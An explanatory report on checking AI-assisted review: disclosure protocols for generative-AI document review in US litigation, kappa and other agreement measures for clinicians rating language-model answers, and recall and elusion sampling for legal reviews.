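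Classifiers came into commercial use for document review in the 2010s, and a federal judge in New York accepted computer-assisted review in 2012. Lawyers call the method technology-assisted review, or TAR. Reviewers code a set of training documents, and the software learns which language patterns go with each code. The lawyers then compare its predictions with human decisions on a separate control set. Once the match is good enough, reviewers read the documents that score above a cut-off and leave the rest unread. In a later version, the software keeps learning from reviewers' decisions as they work.

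Training classifiers on reviewers' decisions made each coding decision more important. In a manual review, a reviewer who wrongly rejects an email loses only that email, but a classifier trained on that mistake may reject similar emails throughout the collection. A record of who coded the training documents therefore became worth keeping.

A language model can start from a prompt, a written description of what is responsive. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend modelling the prompt on the detailed instructions that a team of human reviewers would get. Lawyers test the prompt on a small sample, study the disagreements and revise it. The person who writes the prompt should not see the control documents, for the same reason that the FDA wants device developers kept away from test scans.

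Some of these systems also give a reason for each classification and cite passages from the document, details that a doctor's override log rarely includes. The reason can be convincing even when the classification is wrong, so a reviewer still has to read the document. Running the same model again may also change the classification of a few documents, so the record has to include the original output, not just the prompt.

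The authors are optimistic about AI review software, but three of the five work for Relativity, which sells it. They cite a Relativity study in which the AI found 96% of the responsive documents and human reviewers found about 55%. An independent test might find a smaller gap. But the authors also cite a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents, so purely human review is a poor standard for judging the software.

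### The appendix in James v. Cerebras Systems

Authors are suing Cerebras, alleging that it trained its language models on pirated books. In early July 2026, Magistrate Judge Robert M. Illman of the Northern District of California approved the two sides' agreed protocol for electronically stored information (ESI). The protocol treats generative AI review as its own category. Twigger, a discovery lawyer who also runs a discovery software company, had not seen an earlier agreed protocol that did so.

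A party that uses AI to decide whether to produce, withhold or redact documents must give its opponent the information listed in Appendix 4. The table combines Twigger's account with eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*. The last column shows how the freezer manufacturer might complete the same form.

| Item | What the party must disclose or do | Invented entry |
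|---|---|---|
| Model | Identity, version and hosting of each system, with a statement that the industry generally accepts it as reasonably reliable | Version 4.1, in the vendor's private cloud |
| Documents reviewed | How it chose them, including any earlier filtering | 310,000 emails from 12 employees, after removing duplicates |
| Documents excluded | Which types the AI did not analyse, and how the party reviewed them instead | 6,200 spreadsheets and 900 scanned drawings, read by lawyers |
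| Prompts | All prompts, templates and settings; later changes to prompts, marked up, within three business days | Added "not holding temperature" to the definition of failure |
| People | Identity and qualifications of those who designed, trained and validated the system, and who oversaw the review | Two litigation lawyers and a statistician, with their CVs |
| Results | How the system scores documents, the thresholds, and the number in each category | 20,100 responsive; 1,300 privileged; 281,000 not responsive; 7,600 uncertain |
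| Privilege | Human confirmation of privilege decisions | Lawyers confirmed 1,180 of the 1,300 |
| AI errors | Checks for invented content, over-summarising and misclassification | 3 of 400 explanations quoted words that were not in the email |
| Revisions | How often the party adjusted the model or prompts, and the effect | Four revisions; the last added 850 responsive emails |
| Validation | A statistical test of the documents that the AI discarded | Sample drawn and results attached |
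| Audit trail | Keep prompt logs and configuration records; do all AI processing inside the secure review system | Logs kept for every run |

The three kinds of AI error need different checks. To catch invented content, a reviewer can search the email for the words the AI quoted. Over-summarising is harder to spot, because everything in the summary may be true. If the AI summarised Shah's email as "orders replacement parts", it would leave out the failed tests, and a reviewer would notice only by reading the original. To catch misclassification, someone has to code the email without relying on the AI's answer.

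Human confirmation of privilege could also give less protection than it appears to. In the invented entry, lawyers reviewed the 1,300 emails that the AI marked as privileged and rejected 120. This protects the chain from excessive privilege claims, but it does not help the manufacturer if the AI failed to recognise Cole as a lawyer and put his emails in the responsive pile. A careful party would also search that pile for its lawyers' names before handing anything over.

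The burden of reporting prompt changes is limited because the deadline of three business days applies only to changes made after a party has served its AI review protocol. Lawyers can revise a draft prompt 30 times before then without sending any notices. After that, notice of a change made on a Friday is due by the following Wednesday.

The model version may be harder to record. Twigger points out that review tools can prompt users to relaunch them almost daily, and reads the appendix as requiring a party to document each change of model. Many of these updates will change only the screen layout, and the party may have to rely on its vendor to identify those that affect the model. Recording the version with each batch of documents would at least show which decisions to recheck if an update caused errors.

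Under a companion order, a party may put protected documents into an AI tool only if the tool does not train on them and meets industry security standards. A lawyer who marks a document as protected in the confidentiality field can therefore now limit which AI tools the other side uses to analyse it. Twigger thinks this gives lawyers a reason to mark too many documents, although the order prohibits indiscriminate marking and lets the other side challenge a marking.

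### Duties by agreement

Cerebras and the authors took on these duties voluntarily. Neither Rule 26 nor Rule 34, which covers requests for documents, requires a party to disclose its prompts or report checks for invented content. The Cerebras order does not impose these duties on other litigants who use AI to review documents.

The order now binds both sides, because a judge can punish a breach under Rule 37(b). It also makes lawyers responsible for the "accuracy and completeness of all productions", according to Twigger. Read literally, that is stricter than Rule 26(g), which requires lawyers to certify that they made a reasonable inquiry.

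Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery* calls the ruling a "new benchmark" for such protocols. Lawyers may well copy the agreed protocol, but approving an agreement does not decide what an unwilling party must disclose. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reports that another judge in the same district refused to order disclosure of similar information about an AI review when the plaintiffs in Schulte v. LinkedIn asked for it.

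Courts can still impose terms when the parties disagree. Berman's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* reports that in March 2025, a court in the same district settled a dispute in Andersen v. Stability AI over how far to adapt its model protocol. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* describes past decisions on disclosing the details of TAR as "split". In one, the court let the requesting party see a random sample of the training documents that reviewers had marked not responsive.

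### Whether to disclose prompts

Many lawyers would refuse to hand over their prompts. Rule 26(b)(3) generally protects work product, meaning documents that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation. An opponent with a substantial need for these documents can sometimes get them, but the judge must still protect the lawyers' opinions and legal theories. eDiscovery Today was surprised that the Cerebras parties did not treat their prompts as work product, and Twigger's first reaction was "I would never agree to any of this."

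Some prompts reveal more than others. The chain would learn almost nothing from "Mark emails that discuss compressor failures" beyond what is in its own request. But if it read "Look closely at whether sales staff saw the test results before March," it would learn what the manufacturer's lawyers are worried about.

A lawyer who claims protection for a document review prompt has a respectable argument, but the court decisions so far do not settle the matter. In Warner v. Gilbarco and Morgan v. V2X, courts protected the prompts of people who had used AI to work on their own cases. Those prompts concerned strategy, as Twigger notes, while the Cerebras prompts select documents for production. ACEDS also mentions Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell, in which an expert's prompts were open to discovery.

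The Cerebras order has an exception for "genuinely proprietary" prompts, which a party can withhold if it lists them in a log and lets the opposing lawyers inspect them. This protects trade secrets from business competitors, but it does little to protect work product, because lawyers most want to hide their legal theories from opposing lawyers.

Cerebras probably gave up more than the authors did, since a company accused of training on pirated books is likely to hold far more relevant documents than the writers. Twigger suggests that Cerebras's lawyers expected a detailed agreement to cost less than repeated court disputes. Their firm also represents OpenAI, which, according to Twigger, lost most of its disputes over such information and had to disclose it.

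The case for early agreement is stronger for the party requesting documents. It has the most bargaining power before the review begins, when changing the prompt still takes little work. If the chain notices that the prompt omits freezers "going warm", the manufacturer can add the phrase before running the model on 310,000 emails.

Statistical tests could replace some of this disclosure. A test can estimate how many documents the AI missed, whatever the prompt was. But if nearly all the missed documents are complaints from shop managers, the overall figure may look good even though the chain loses its best evidence. Reading the prompt can reveal a gap like that, though a well-written prompt can also produce poor results.

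A reasonable compromise is to share the prompt that defines responsiveness, since it applies the opponent's request, and withhold any prompt that assigns issue tags, since it reflects the lawyers' own view of the case. The Cerebras appendix does not distinguish between the two, so lawyers working under it should assume the other side will read every prompt they write.

### The protocol proposed in EEOC v. Tesla

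The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against workplace discrimination, is suing Tesla in federal court for discrimination. Eight months before the Cerebras order, the two parties proposed a much shorter clause. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) quotes the clause, in which Tesla gives notice that it may use TAR or generative AI after narrowing the documents with search terms.

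| | EEOC v. Tesla | James v. Cerebras Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed by the parties | Agreed by the parties and entered by the judge |
| When the duties begin | When AI is to replace lawyers' review for responsiveness | When AI helps decide whether to produce, withhold or redact |
| Disclosure | Whatever the other side needs to negotiate "on an informed basis" | The items in Appendix 4 |
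| Prompts | Not mentioned | All of them, with later changes |
| Measuring the results | The parties try to agree on a sound method | Method set out in advance |

The Tesla clause would still work if the company changed its software halfway through the case, but it leaves most of the difficult questions open. TransPerfect Legal, which advises on such reviews, asks whether parties need to name the language model at all, since TAR protocols do not require them to disclose the underlying algorithm. It also asks whether courts will start to require prompts, even though parties rarely share their detailed TAR review instructions. The Cerebras appendix requires parties to disclose both the model's name and the prompts, but it binds only the two sides that agreed to it.

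Both protocols allow a party to run search terms before the AI, and each step can lose documents. If the search terms catch 80% of the responsive emails and the AI then identifies 90% of those, the party finds only 72% of the responsive emails. The Cerebras protocol requires a party that plans to combine methods to disclose this, compare the number of hits with and without the combination, and let its opponent sample the excluded documents. The Tesla clause discloses the combination but provides for neither check.

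The Cerebras version is expensive, and Twigger doubts anyone without ample money and sophisticated vendors could comply with it. In a dispute over 5,000 emails, the parties could instead start from the Tesla clause and add the model version, the responsiveness prompt and a lawyer's confirmation of each privilege claim. A small firm could record all of that in an afternoon, apart from the privilege decisions, which its lawyers would have to make anyway.

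## Writing questions that reviewers answer consistently

People who check a chatbot's advice to patients, like lawyers who code documents, can often compare one reviewer's answer only with another's. If two reviewers often disagree about the same item, the result depends on who did the review. Agreement does not prove that they are right, because both can overlook the same mistake. But measuring it takes fairly little effort and helps an organisation find the questions that need rewriting.

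### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two doctors read the same 100 answers that a language model wrote for patients and decide whether each answer leaves out an important warning.

| | Doctor B: warning missing | Doctor B: nothing missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: warning missing | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Doctor A: nothing missing | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The doctors agreed on 90 of the 100 answers. But each of them chose "nothing missing" 93% of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. Both would choose "nothing missing" for 86.5% of the answers (0.93 × 0.93) and "warning missing" for 0.5% (0.07 × 0.07), so they would agree on 87% by chance.

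Cohen's kappa (κ) is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *How consistent is the interpretation of renal scarring in pediatric patients* sets out a common convention in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

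If missing warnings were common, the same 90% agreement would give a very different kappa. Suppose both doctors found a warning missing in 40 answers, both found none missing in 50, and they disagreed about the other 10, with each doctor alone reporting a missing warning in five. The agreement expected by chance would be about 50%, and kappa would be 0.80.

A low kappa can be informative even when errors are rare, because reviewers who seldom report errors will agree on most items by chance. Kappa was low in the doctors' table, where the doctors between them reported a missing warning in 12 answers but agreed on only two. Some researchers treat a low kappa in such cases as a quirk of the formula. In *TS-Skill* (2026), which tests language models on data that change over time, experts accepted 97% of the questions that one model had written, and chance-corrected agreement was close to zero.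 The paper warns against reading this as low agreement, which is fair for the questions the experts accepted. But two people who each rejected 3% of the questions at random would agree 94% of the time, so the experts' high agreement is little evidence that they could recognise a bad question.

Kappa and other agreement statistics make different assumptions about chance. In *Magnetic resonance imaging in diagnosis of indeterminate breast (BIRADS 3 & 4A)*, four radiologists' ratings scored 0.21 on kappa ("fair" agreement) and 0.65 on an alternative called AC1 ("substantial" agreement). A team should choose its statistic before it sees the results and publish the full table so that readers can calculate the others.

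### One overall score or a list of defects

An overall score is quick to give, and it lets a reviewer penalize an answer for a fault that the form doesn't list. However, two reviewers may both give an answer 3 out of 5 for unrelated reasons, or they may notice the same fault and score the answer differently, one giving it 2 and the other 4.

Averages can also hide a dangerous fault. In *Four general‐purpose large language models*, three knee surgeons rated chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities, including harm, and the final score was the average of all 13. An answer with the worst mark for harm and full marks for everything else would score 4.7. If reviewers listed defects instead, a hospital could reject that answer for harm alone.

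The surgeons had adapted QUEST, a framework that Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues developed in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024) after reviewing 142 studies. A team can choose which of QUEST's 17 qualities suit its task, and it does not have to average the ratings into a single score.

Breaking a review into smaller parts makes reviewers agree more on some questions and less on others. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians assess 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. The table shows how closely the physicians agreed, measured by a version of kappa. The two sentence-level figures come from different ways of combining the ratings.

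| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Tells the patient about risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

A physician can usually judge whether a sentence is true by reading it alone, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Risks are hard to judge from either a single sentence or the whole answer, because the physician has to notice that a warning is missing. A more specific question, such as "Does the answer tell the patient when to call an ambulance?", might help.

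The physicians also rated colleagues' answers much lower for correctness when reviewing them whole (0.78 out of 1) than when reviewing them sentence by sentence (0.99). Those answers were shorter than the language models' answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that length influenced the ratings. Sentence-by-sentence review took almost twice as long (460 seconds per answer, against 239), but checking three sentences instead of six removed most of the difference.

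A form has too many overlapping questions if the marks for several of them nearly always rise and fall together. *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA* (2024) found this problem in an earlier form and, with four physicians' help, cut its twelve qualities to six. A form has too few questions if reviewers keep commenting on faults that no question covers.

### Yes/no questions and scales

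A scale can separate a trivial fault from a serious one, but reviewers have to agree on where each level begins. Radiologists have had trouble agreeing in RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review programme. A radiologist who reads a new scan also scores a colleague's report on an earlier scan of the same patient. On the original scale, 1 meant agreement and 2 to 4 meant increasingly serious disagreement.

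In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 radiologists scored the same 25 cases. According to Health Imaging, kappa was only 0.11 and rose to 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scores to two categories. Every case involved a discrepancy, so there were no easy agreements to raise the figure. The College has since cut the scale to three levels.

Better wording would not solve all of RADPEER's problems. Radiologists report fewer disagreements in programmes like it than in blinded studies, where the rate can reach 30% or more. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* notes that some people attribute the difference to a reluctance to criticise colleagues, though research samples also contain more abnormal scans.

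Five-point scales remain common in healthcare. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025. At least 24 used a five-point scale, and very few used a checklist. Some of the studies reported that reviewers struggled to tell neighbouring levels apart. Bologna and colleagues merged their five levels into three before calculating agreement, because separating "agree" from "partially agree" added variation but no useful information.

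Yes/no questions avoid this problem, but reviewers still disagree about borderline cases. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of language models, includes physicians' decisions on whether an answer meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 such cases, most of them judged by two physicians. Since the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 35% disagreement. Kappa was therefore a little under 0.4, which indicates only "fair" agreement.

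A yes/no question is the better default when the answer leads to a yes/no decision, such as whether to send a reply to a patient. A scale suits a quality that varies by degree, provided the organisation will treat a 2 differently from a 3. Otherwise, the extra levels only give reviewers more to disagree about. Warning signs in the data include a reviewer who never uses the top mark, many answers clustered in the middle of the scale, and two reviewers whose scores regularly differ by one.

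### Codes, comments and severity levels

An organisation can count fixed codes and compare them between reviewers, while free text lets reviewers describe problems nobody expected. Both have failed in drug alert records, which include the menu entry "physician approved override" and comment boxes full of meaningless characters. If "other" is one of the most common choices, the list lacks a code that people need. If two reviewers keep choosing different codes for the same fault, the codes probably overlap.

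Forms usually work best when the reviewer chooses a code and adds a short comment if the code is "other" or the fault is serious. After a few hundred reviews, someone can read the comments and turn frequent complaints into new codes.

Severity levels need definitions that reviewers can apply to a particular case. A form for checking advice to patients might use these:

| Severity | What would happen if the patient followed the advice | Example |
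|---|---|---|
| Low | No harm | The answer gives the wrong name for a routine test |
| Medium | Temporary harm or delayed treatment | The answer recommends a cream that will irritate the rash |
| High | A realistic risk of lasting injury or death | The answer tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday |

These levels depend on how much harm the mistake would cause and exclude how likely the patient is to notice it. If a form combines the two, reviewers who think about the worst outcome will give different ratings from those who think about the most likely one.

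*Inter-observer agreement improves with PERCIST 1.0 as opposed to qualitative evaluation* provides some evidence that defined criteria help reviewers agree. Eight readers judged scans of lung cancer patients both by general impression and with PERCIST, a set of criteria based on measurements. Agreement between pairs of readers (kappa) ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 by impression and from 0.60 to 0.88 with the criteria. The improvement is likely to be smaller for reviewers of text, because they can rarely replace a judgement with a measurement.

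Many studies of language models do not define their terms clearly. Yang and colleagues found that "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study, and that five of the 71 studies did not define the qualities they measured. Akinci D'Antonoli, in *Reproducibility of radiomics quality score*, reports low agreement even between people using a popular form for rating research on medical images.

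An organisation should measure reviewers' agreement on whether a fault exists separately from their agreement on its severity. If reviewers find the same faults but rate them differently, the severity levels need clearer definitions.

### A "cannot tell" option

Without a "don't know" option, a reviewer who does not know the answer has to guess, and readers of the record cannot tell the guess from a considered judgement.

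In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026), ten physicians marked answers correct or incorrect and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, which suggests they used the option sensibly. But the rates varied widely, and some physicians abstained on more than 40% of answers to the hardest questions. They may have been more cautious than their colleagues, or the questions may have been further from their specialty.

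Language models that marked the same answers rarely abstained. Seven of the nine did so at most 0.51% of the time, and two never did. An organisation that uses software to complete part of its form therefore cannot assume that the software will flag uncertain answers.

Reviewers can also use "cannot tell" to avoid work, so the form should make them choose a reason. For example, "I need the patient's kidney results" is a request for information, while "outside my specialty" means someone else should do the review. The form in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* had a further option for questions with no clear scientific consensus.

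Any report on agreement should include how often reviewers abstained. Philipp and colleagues left abstentions out of their kappa calculation, as researchers have to for a two-answer question. When abstentions are left out, a team could raise its kappa by encouraging reviewers to skip difficult cases.

### Instructions and practice cases

Reviewers of the same text can disagree when their instructions don't say how to treat information that the text only implies. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), physicians checked Chinese medical answers against lists of requirements. Many low-agreement cases involved answers that were broadly plausible but did not state, for example, when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid. Some physicians would count the requirement as met and others would not. An instruction such as "Mark the warning as missing unless the answer states it" could settle this.

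Training matters too, but studies often don't report it. Tam and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers in the 142 studies they examined had adequate training. Only five studies reported Cohen's kappa, and only 41 stated that reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written the text.

The HealthBench data do not support blaming disagreements on a few unusually strict reviewers. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their answers, while differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

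Practice cases should test the questions as well as the reviewers. Before a review begins, each reviewer could independently complete the form for 50 cases, about half of them with known faults. The team would then calculate kappa for each question, rewrite those with the lowest agreement and repeat the test. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes a similar process, in which researchers used disagreements between a person and several language models to find checklist items that needed revision.

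Each round needs enough cases, and they must be new because reviewers will remember discussing the old ones. Tam and colleagues suggest repeating the process until reviewers reach a consensus, such as a kappa of at least 0.7, and their example for an emergency department starts with ten outputs. With only ten cases, half of them faulty, changing one answer can move kappa from 0.6 to 0.8, so a team that keeps repeating the test will eventually pass by luck.

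### Settling disagreements

Two reviewers can disagree because they interpret the question differently or because one of them missed something. The remedy depends on which it was.

In one comparison of legal document review, seven teams coded the same 28,000 documents, and all seven agreed on only 43%. Every team marked the same 34% not responsive and the same 9% responsive. Of the 66% that at least one team marked responsive, all seven agreed on only about a seventh. Unanimity among seven teams is a demanding test, though, because if each team had independently made mistakes on 11% of the documents, all seven would have agreed on only about 44%.

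Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, attributed most inconsistent judgments of whether a document is responsive to human error rather than differences of opinion. If that is right, longer instructions will prevent only some of the disagreements. Showing the reviewer the document again may be enough to correct an error.

For disagreements that remain, organisations mainly use three methods of adjudication:

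| Method | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A third reviewer decides | Quick, and the third opinion can be independent | One more opinion may also be wrong |
| The two reviewers discuss it | They can find a missed fact or an unclear instruction | The junior reviewer may give in to the senior one |
| An expert panel decides | Suits difficult and important cases | Slow and expensive |

Philipp and colleagues had an extra physician vote on 2,770 unresolved answers, which settled 2,537 of them (91.6%). A third vote between "correct" and "incorrect" always breaks a tie, so this rate is less impressive than it sounds. The other 233 stayed unresolved because of abstentions. The extra votes also created 120 new ties, probably where one of the original two physicians had abstained.

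A sensible procedure for a hospital or law firm would be to start with a short discussion, then use a third reviewer who has not seen the earlier answers. It could reserve the panel for cases with a high severity rating. Whichever method it uses, it should save the original answers before anyone discusses them:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Warning missing, high severity |
| Reviewer B | Nothing missing |
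| Cause of disagreement | B did not notice that the patient takes a blood thinner |
| Final answer | Warning missing, high severity |
| Decided by | A and B, after discussion |

If the hospital kept only the final answer, it could not calculate kappa or notice that B often misses drug interactions. It also could not tell whether junior reviewers always back down, or whether they were right when they did. Averaging scores loses the same information, since marks of 5, 5 and 2 have the same average as three marks of 4.

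### When the disagreement is real

Some people object that adjudication creates false certainty. Competent doctors do disagree about treatment, and lawyers about privilege. These critics argue that a form that forces everyone towards one answer destroys useful information, and that a high kappa may only mean that training taught reviewers to hide their doubts.

HealthBench offers a partial test of this view. Physicians had already labelled the conversations according to whether they involved uncertainty and of what kind.

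| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Share with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge itself is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is unclear | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information and unclear wording, which are often fixable, were associated with twice as much disagreement. Disagreement was no more common when the medicine itself was uncertain, perhaps because physicians who are unsure about a treatment can still agree that a good answer should mention the doubt. An organisation should therefore check for a missing test result or an ambiguous question before it decides that its experts hold different views.

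But these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so the objection still partly holds. Some of the remaining variation may come from individual reviewers judging the same case differently on different occasions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement has this cause. An organisation can check its own reviewers' consistency by giving them a few of their old cases again without telling them.

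If reviewers have the same information, understand the question and give the same answers when asked again, their disagreement is probably real. The adjudicator should then be able to record "reviewers disagree" as the finding, with the reasons on each side. The organisation still has to act. In the freezer lawsuit, the manufacturer must either produce the disputed paragraph or withhold it. It could withhold the paragraph and record internally that two senior lawyers disagreed about whether Cole was giving legal advice. If the supermarket chain challenges the privilege claim, the manufacturer's lawyers will already know that it is one of their weaker ones.

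## Checking completed reviews by blind sampling

When a review covers half a million documents, nobody can recheck every doubtful decision, so an expert recodes a random sample without seeing the original answers. The results give an estimate of how many responsive documents the whole review missed. Maura Grossman wrote the best-known instructions for doing this as the court's special master in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a lawsuit against chicken producers. The magistrate judge, Gilbert (2018), applied them to every party, whether it used software or had people read everything.

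### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The check begins when a party believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents. The party divides its collection into three groups and draws a random sample from each:

| Group | Sample |
|---|---|
| Marked responsive, including privileged documents | 500 |
| Read and rejected by a person | 500 |
| Excluded by software, so nobody read them | 2,000 |

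If people read every document, the last group does not exist, and the party samples 2,500 rejected documents instead.

The party then mixes the samples and removes any sign of each document's source or earlier coding. A lawyer familiar with the case codes all 3,000 documents again. This lawyer may have worked on the original review, as long as the earlier coding stays hidden.

The results go into a table with one row per document. These rows are invented:

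| Document | Group | Responsive | Privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-004417 | Marked responsive | Yes | No |
| C-118205 | Rejected by a person | Yes | No |
| C-390662 | Excluded by software | No | Not assessed |

The opponent and the special master receive the table, the recall estimate, and a copy of every responsive, unprivileged document in the sample that the party had not already produced or set aside for production. In this example, the only such document is C-118205. The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the rejected groups still contain many responsive documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party continues the review and repeats the test as needed. If the sides cannot agree, the special master decides.

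The opponent does not receive documents like C-390662, so it has to trust the expert's judgment that they are not responsive.

### Calculating recall

Suppose a party has 550,000 documents and the expert's coding produces these results:

| Group | Documents | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 50,000 | 450 of 500 | 45,000 |
| Rejected by people | 100,000 | 25 of 500 | 5,000 |
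| Excluded by software | 400,000 | 50 of 2,000 | 10,000 |

Recall = 45,000 / (45,000 + 5,000 + 10,000) = 75%

Reviewers had seen and rejected a third of the missed documents. Clearer instructions or a second reading might have prevented those mistakes, but better software would not have.

The estimate is sensitive to the expert's own mistakes because each document sampled from the two rejected groups represents 200 others. If the expert overlooked ten responsive documents there, the review actually missed 17,000 documents, and recall was 73%.

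### Deriving the interval

A different random sample would have given a slightly different estimate. If a share p of the n sampled documents is responsive, the estimated number of responsive documents in a group of N has a standard error of N × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Group | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 50,000 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) | 671 |
| Rejected by people | 100,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) | 975 |
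| Excluded by software | 400,000 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / 2,000) | 1,396 |

The standard error for all the missed documents together is √(975² + 1,396²), or 1,703.

Recall is F / (F + M), where F is the number of responsive documents found (45,000) and M the number missed (15,000). One more document in F raises recall by about M / (F + M)², and one more in M lowers it by about F / (F + M)². Combining the two sources of error gives:

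Standard error of recall = √((15,000 × 671)² + (45,000 × 1,703)²) / 60,000² = 0.0215

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.2 percentage points, either way, so recall is between roughly 71% and 79%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the missed documents, which is a good reason to take most of the sample from the rejected groups.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that this kind of calculation often produces intervals that are too narrow. Webber recommends simulating many plausible counts of responsive documents in each part of the collection and taking the middle 95% of the resulting recall figures. The choice of method matters most when the sample contains few responsive documents.

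Small samples can also make a review's recall look higher than it is. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25%, but samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents give an average estimate of 31%. About one time in 20, the unretrieved sample contains nothing relevant and recall appears to be perfect. A party that checks its own work therefore has an incentive to sample as little as possible, unless an order sets the sample sizes in advance.

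### Choosing a sample size

The Cerebras protocol sets a margin of error rather than a fixed number of documents. According to eDiscovery Today, a party must sample enough of the documents its AI excluded to achieve 95% confidence with a margin of 2 percentage points. The usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Nobody knows p beforehand, so lawyers commonly use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A 2-point margin then needs 2,401 documents and a 5-point margin needs 385. The size of the collection makes very little difference unless the collection is small.

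Ahmadia and colleagues warn that lawyers often misuse the figure of 385. To measure recall within 5 percentage points, the sample must contain about 385 *responsive* documents. If only 2% of a collection is responsive, someone would have to read about 19,250 randomly chosen documents to find that many.

In one example, a party samples 1,500 discarded documents from a collection with 2% responsive material and finds ten responsive documents that the review missed. The recall estimate is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The interval should be even wider, because the calculation treats the total number of responsive documents as known, when it is an estimate from an earlier sample.

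For most cases, Ahmadia and colleagues prefer one random sample of the whole collection, because it is simpler than sampling each group separately. With 3,000 documents from the collection of 550,000, the margin of error would be about 4.7 points, compared with 4.2 under the Broiler protocol. The loss of accuracy is small, but the single sample would include only about 270 documents marked responsive, so it would measure precision less well.

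### How a 3% elusion rate can hide low recall

The Cerebras parties also expect the elusion rate to be no higher than 3%. A review can meet that limit and still miss many relevant documents. Suppose it finds 9,000 relevant documents and discards 190,000 documents, 3% of which are relevant. It has missed 5,700 relevant documents, so its recall is 9,000 / 14,700, or 61%.

The same elusion rate can accompany almost any level of recall:

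| Relevant documents found | Missed, at 3% of 190,000 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5,700 | 26% |
| 9,000 | 5,700 | 61% |
| 60,000 | 5,700 | 91% |

If the party had found 9,000 relevant documents, it would need an elusion rate of about 1.6% to reach 75% recall. A limit on elusion is therefore hard to interpret until the parties know how many relevant documents the review found.

In practice, the margin for a sample of 2,401 is smaller than 2 points, because the formula assumed an elusion rate of 50%. At the 3% limit, the margin is about 0.7 points, which puts recall between 56% and 67%. With a 2-point margin, true elusion could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, and recall anywhere from 83% down to 49%.

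A review can miss relevant documents even when the sample contains none. By a common rule of thumb, if a sample of 300 discarded documents includes no relevant ones, the elusion rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If 190,000 documents were discarded, the review could still have missed almost 1,900 relevant ones.

An elusion test also usually covers only the documents that software excluded and assumes that people coded everything else correctly. In the Broiler example, that method would give a recall of 83% (50,000 / 60,000) instead of 75%.

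### Comparing elusion tests with blind samples

Real reviews have produced much larger gaps. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues had ten barristers review 169,000 documents for an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company (*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, 2024). For six topics, the researchers compared elusion tests of a commercial review tool with a blind sample like the one in the Broiler protocol. An independent reviewer recoded the elusion samples.

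| Topic | Recall from the blind sample | Elusion test by the original reviewer | Same elusion sample, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

The original reviewers' elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 points in five topics and understated it by 14 points in the sixth. O'Halloran and colleagues partly blame bias, since a reviewer who knows that a sample comes from the discard pile expects to find nothing in it. Bias cannot be the whole explanation, because the independent reviewer's estimates were higher than the original reviewers' in three topics and lower in two. The test can also be unstable, as in Topic 9, where two people got estimates of 91% and 40% from the same documents.

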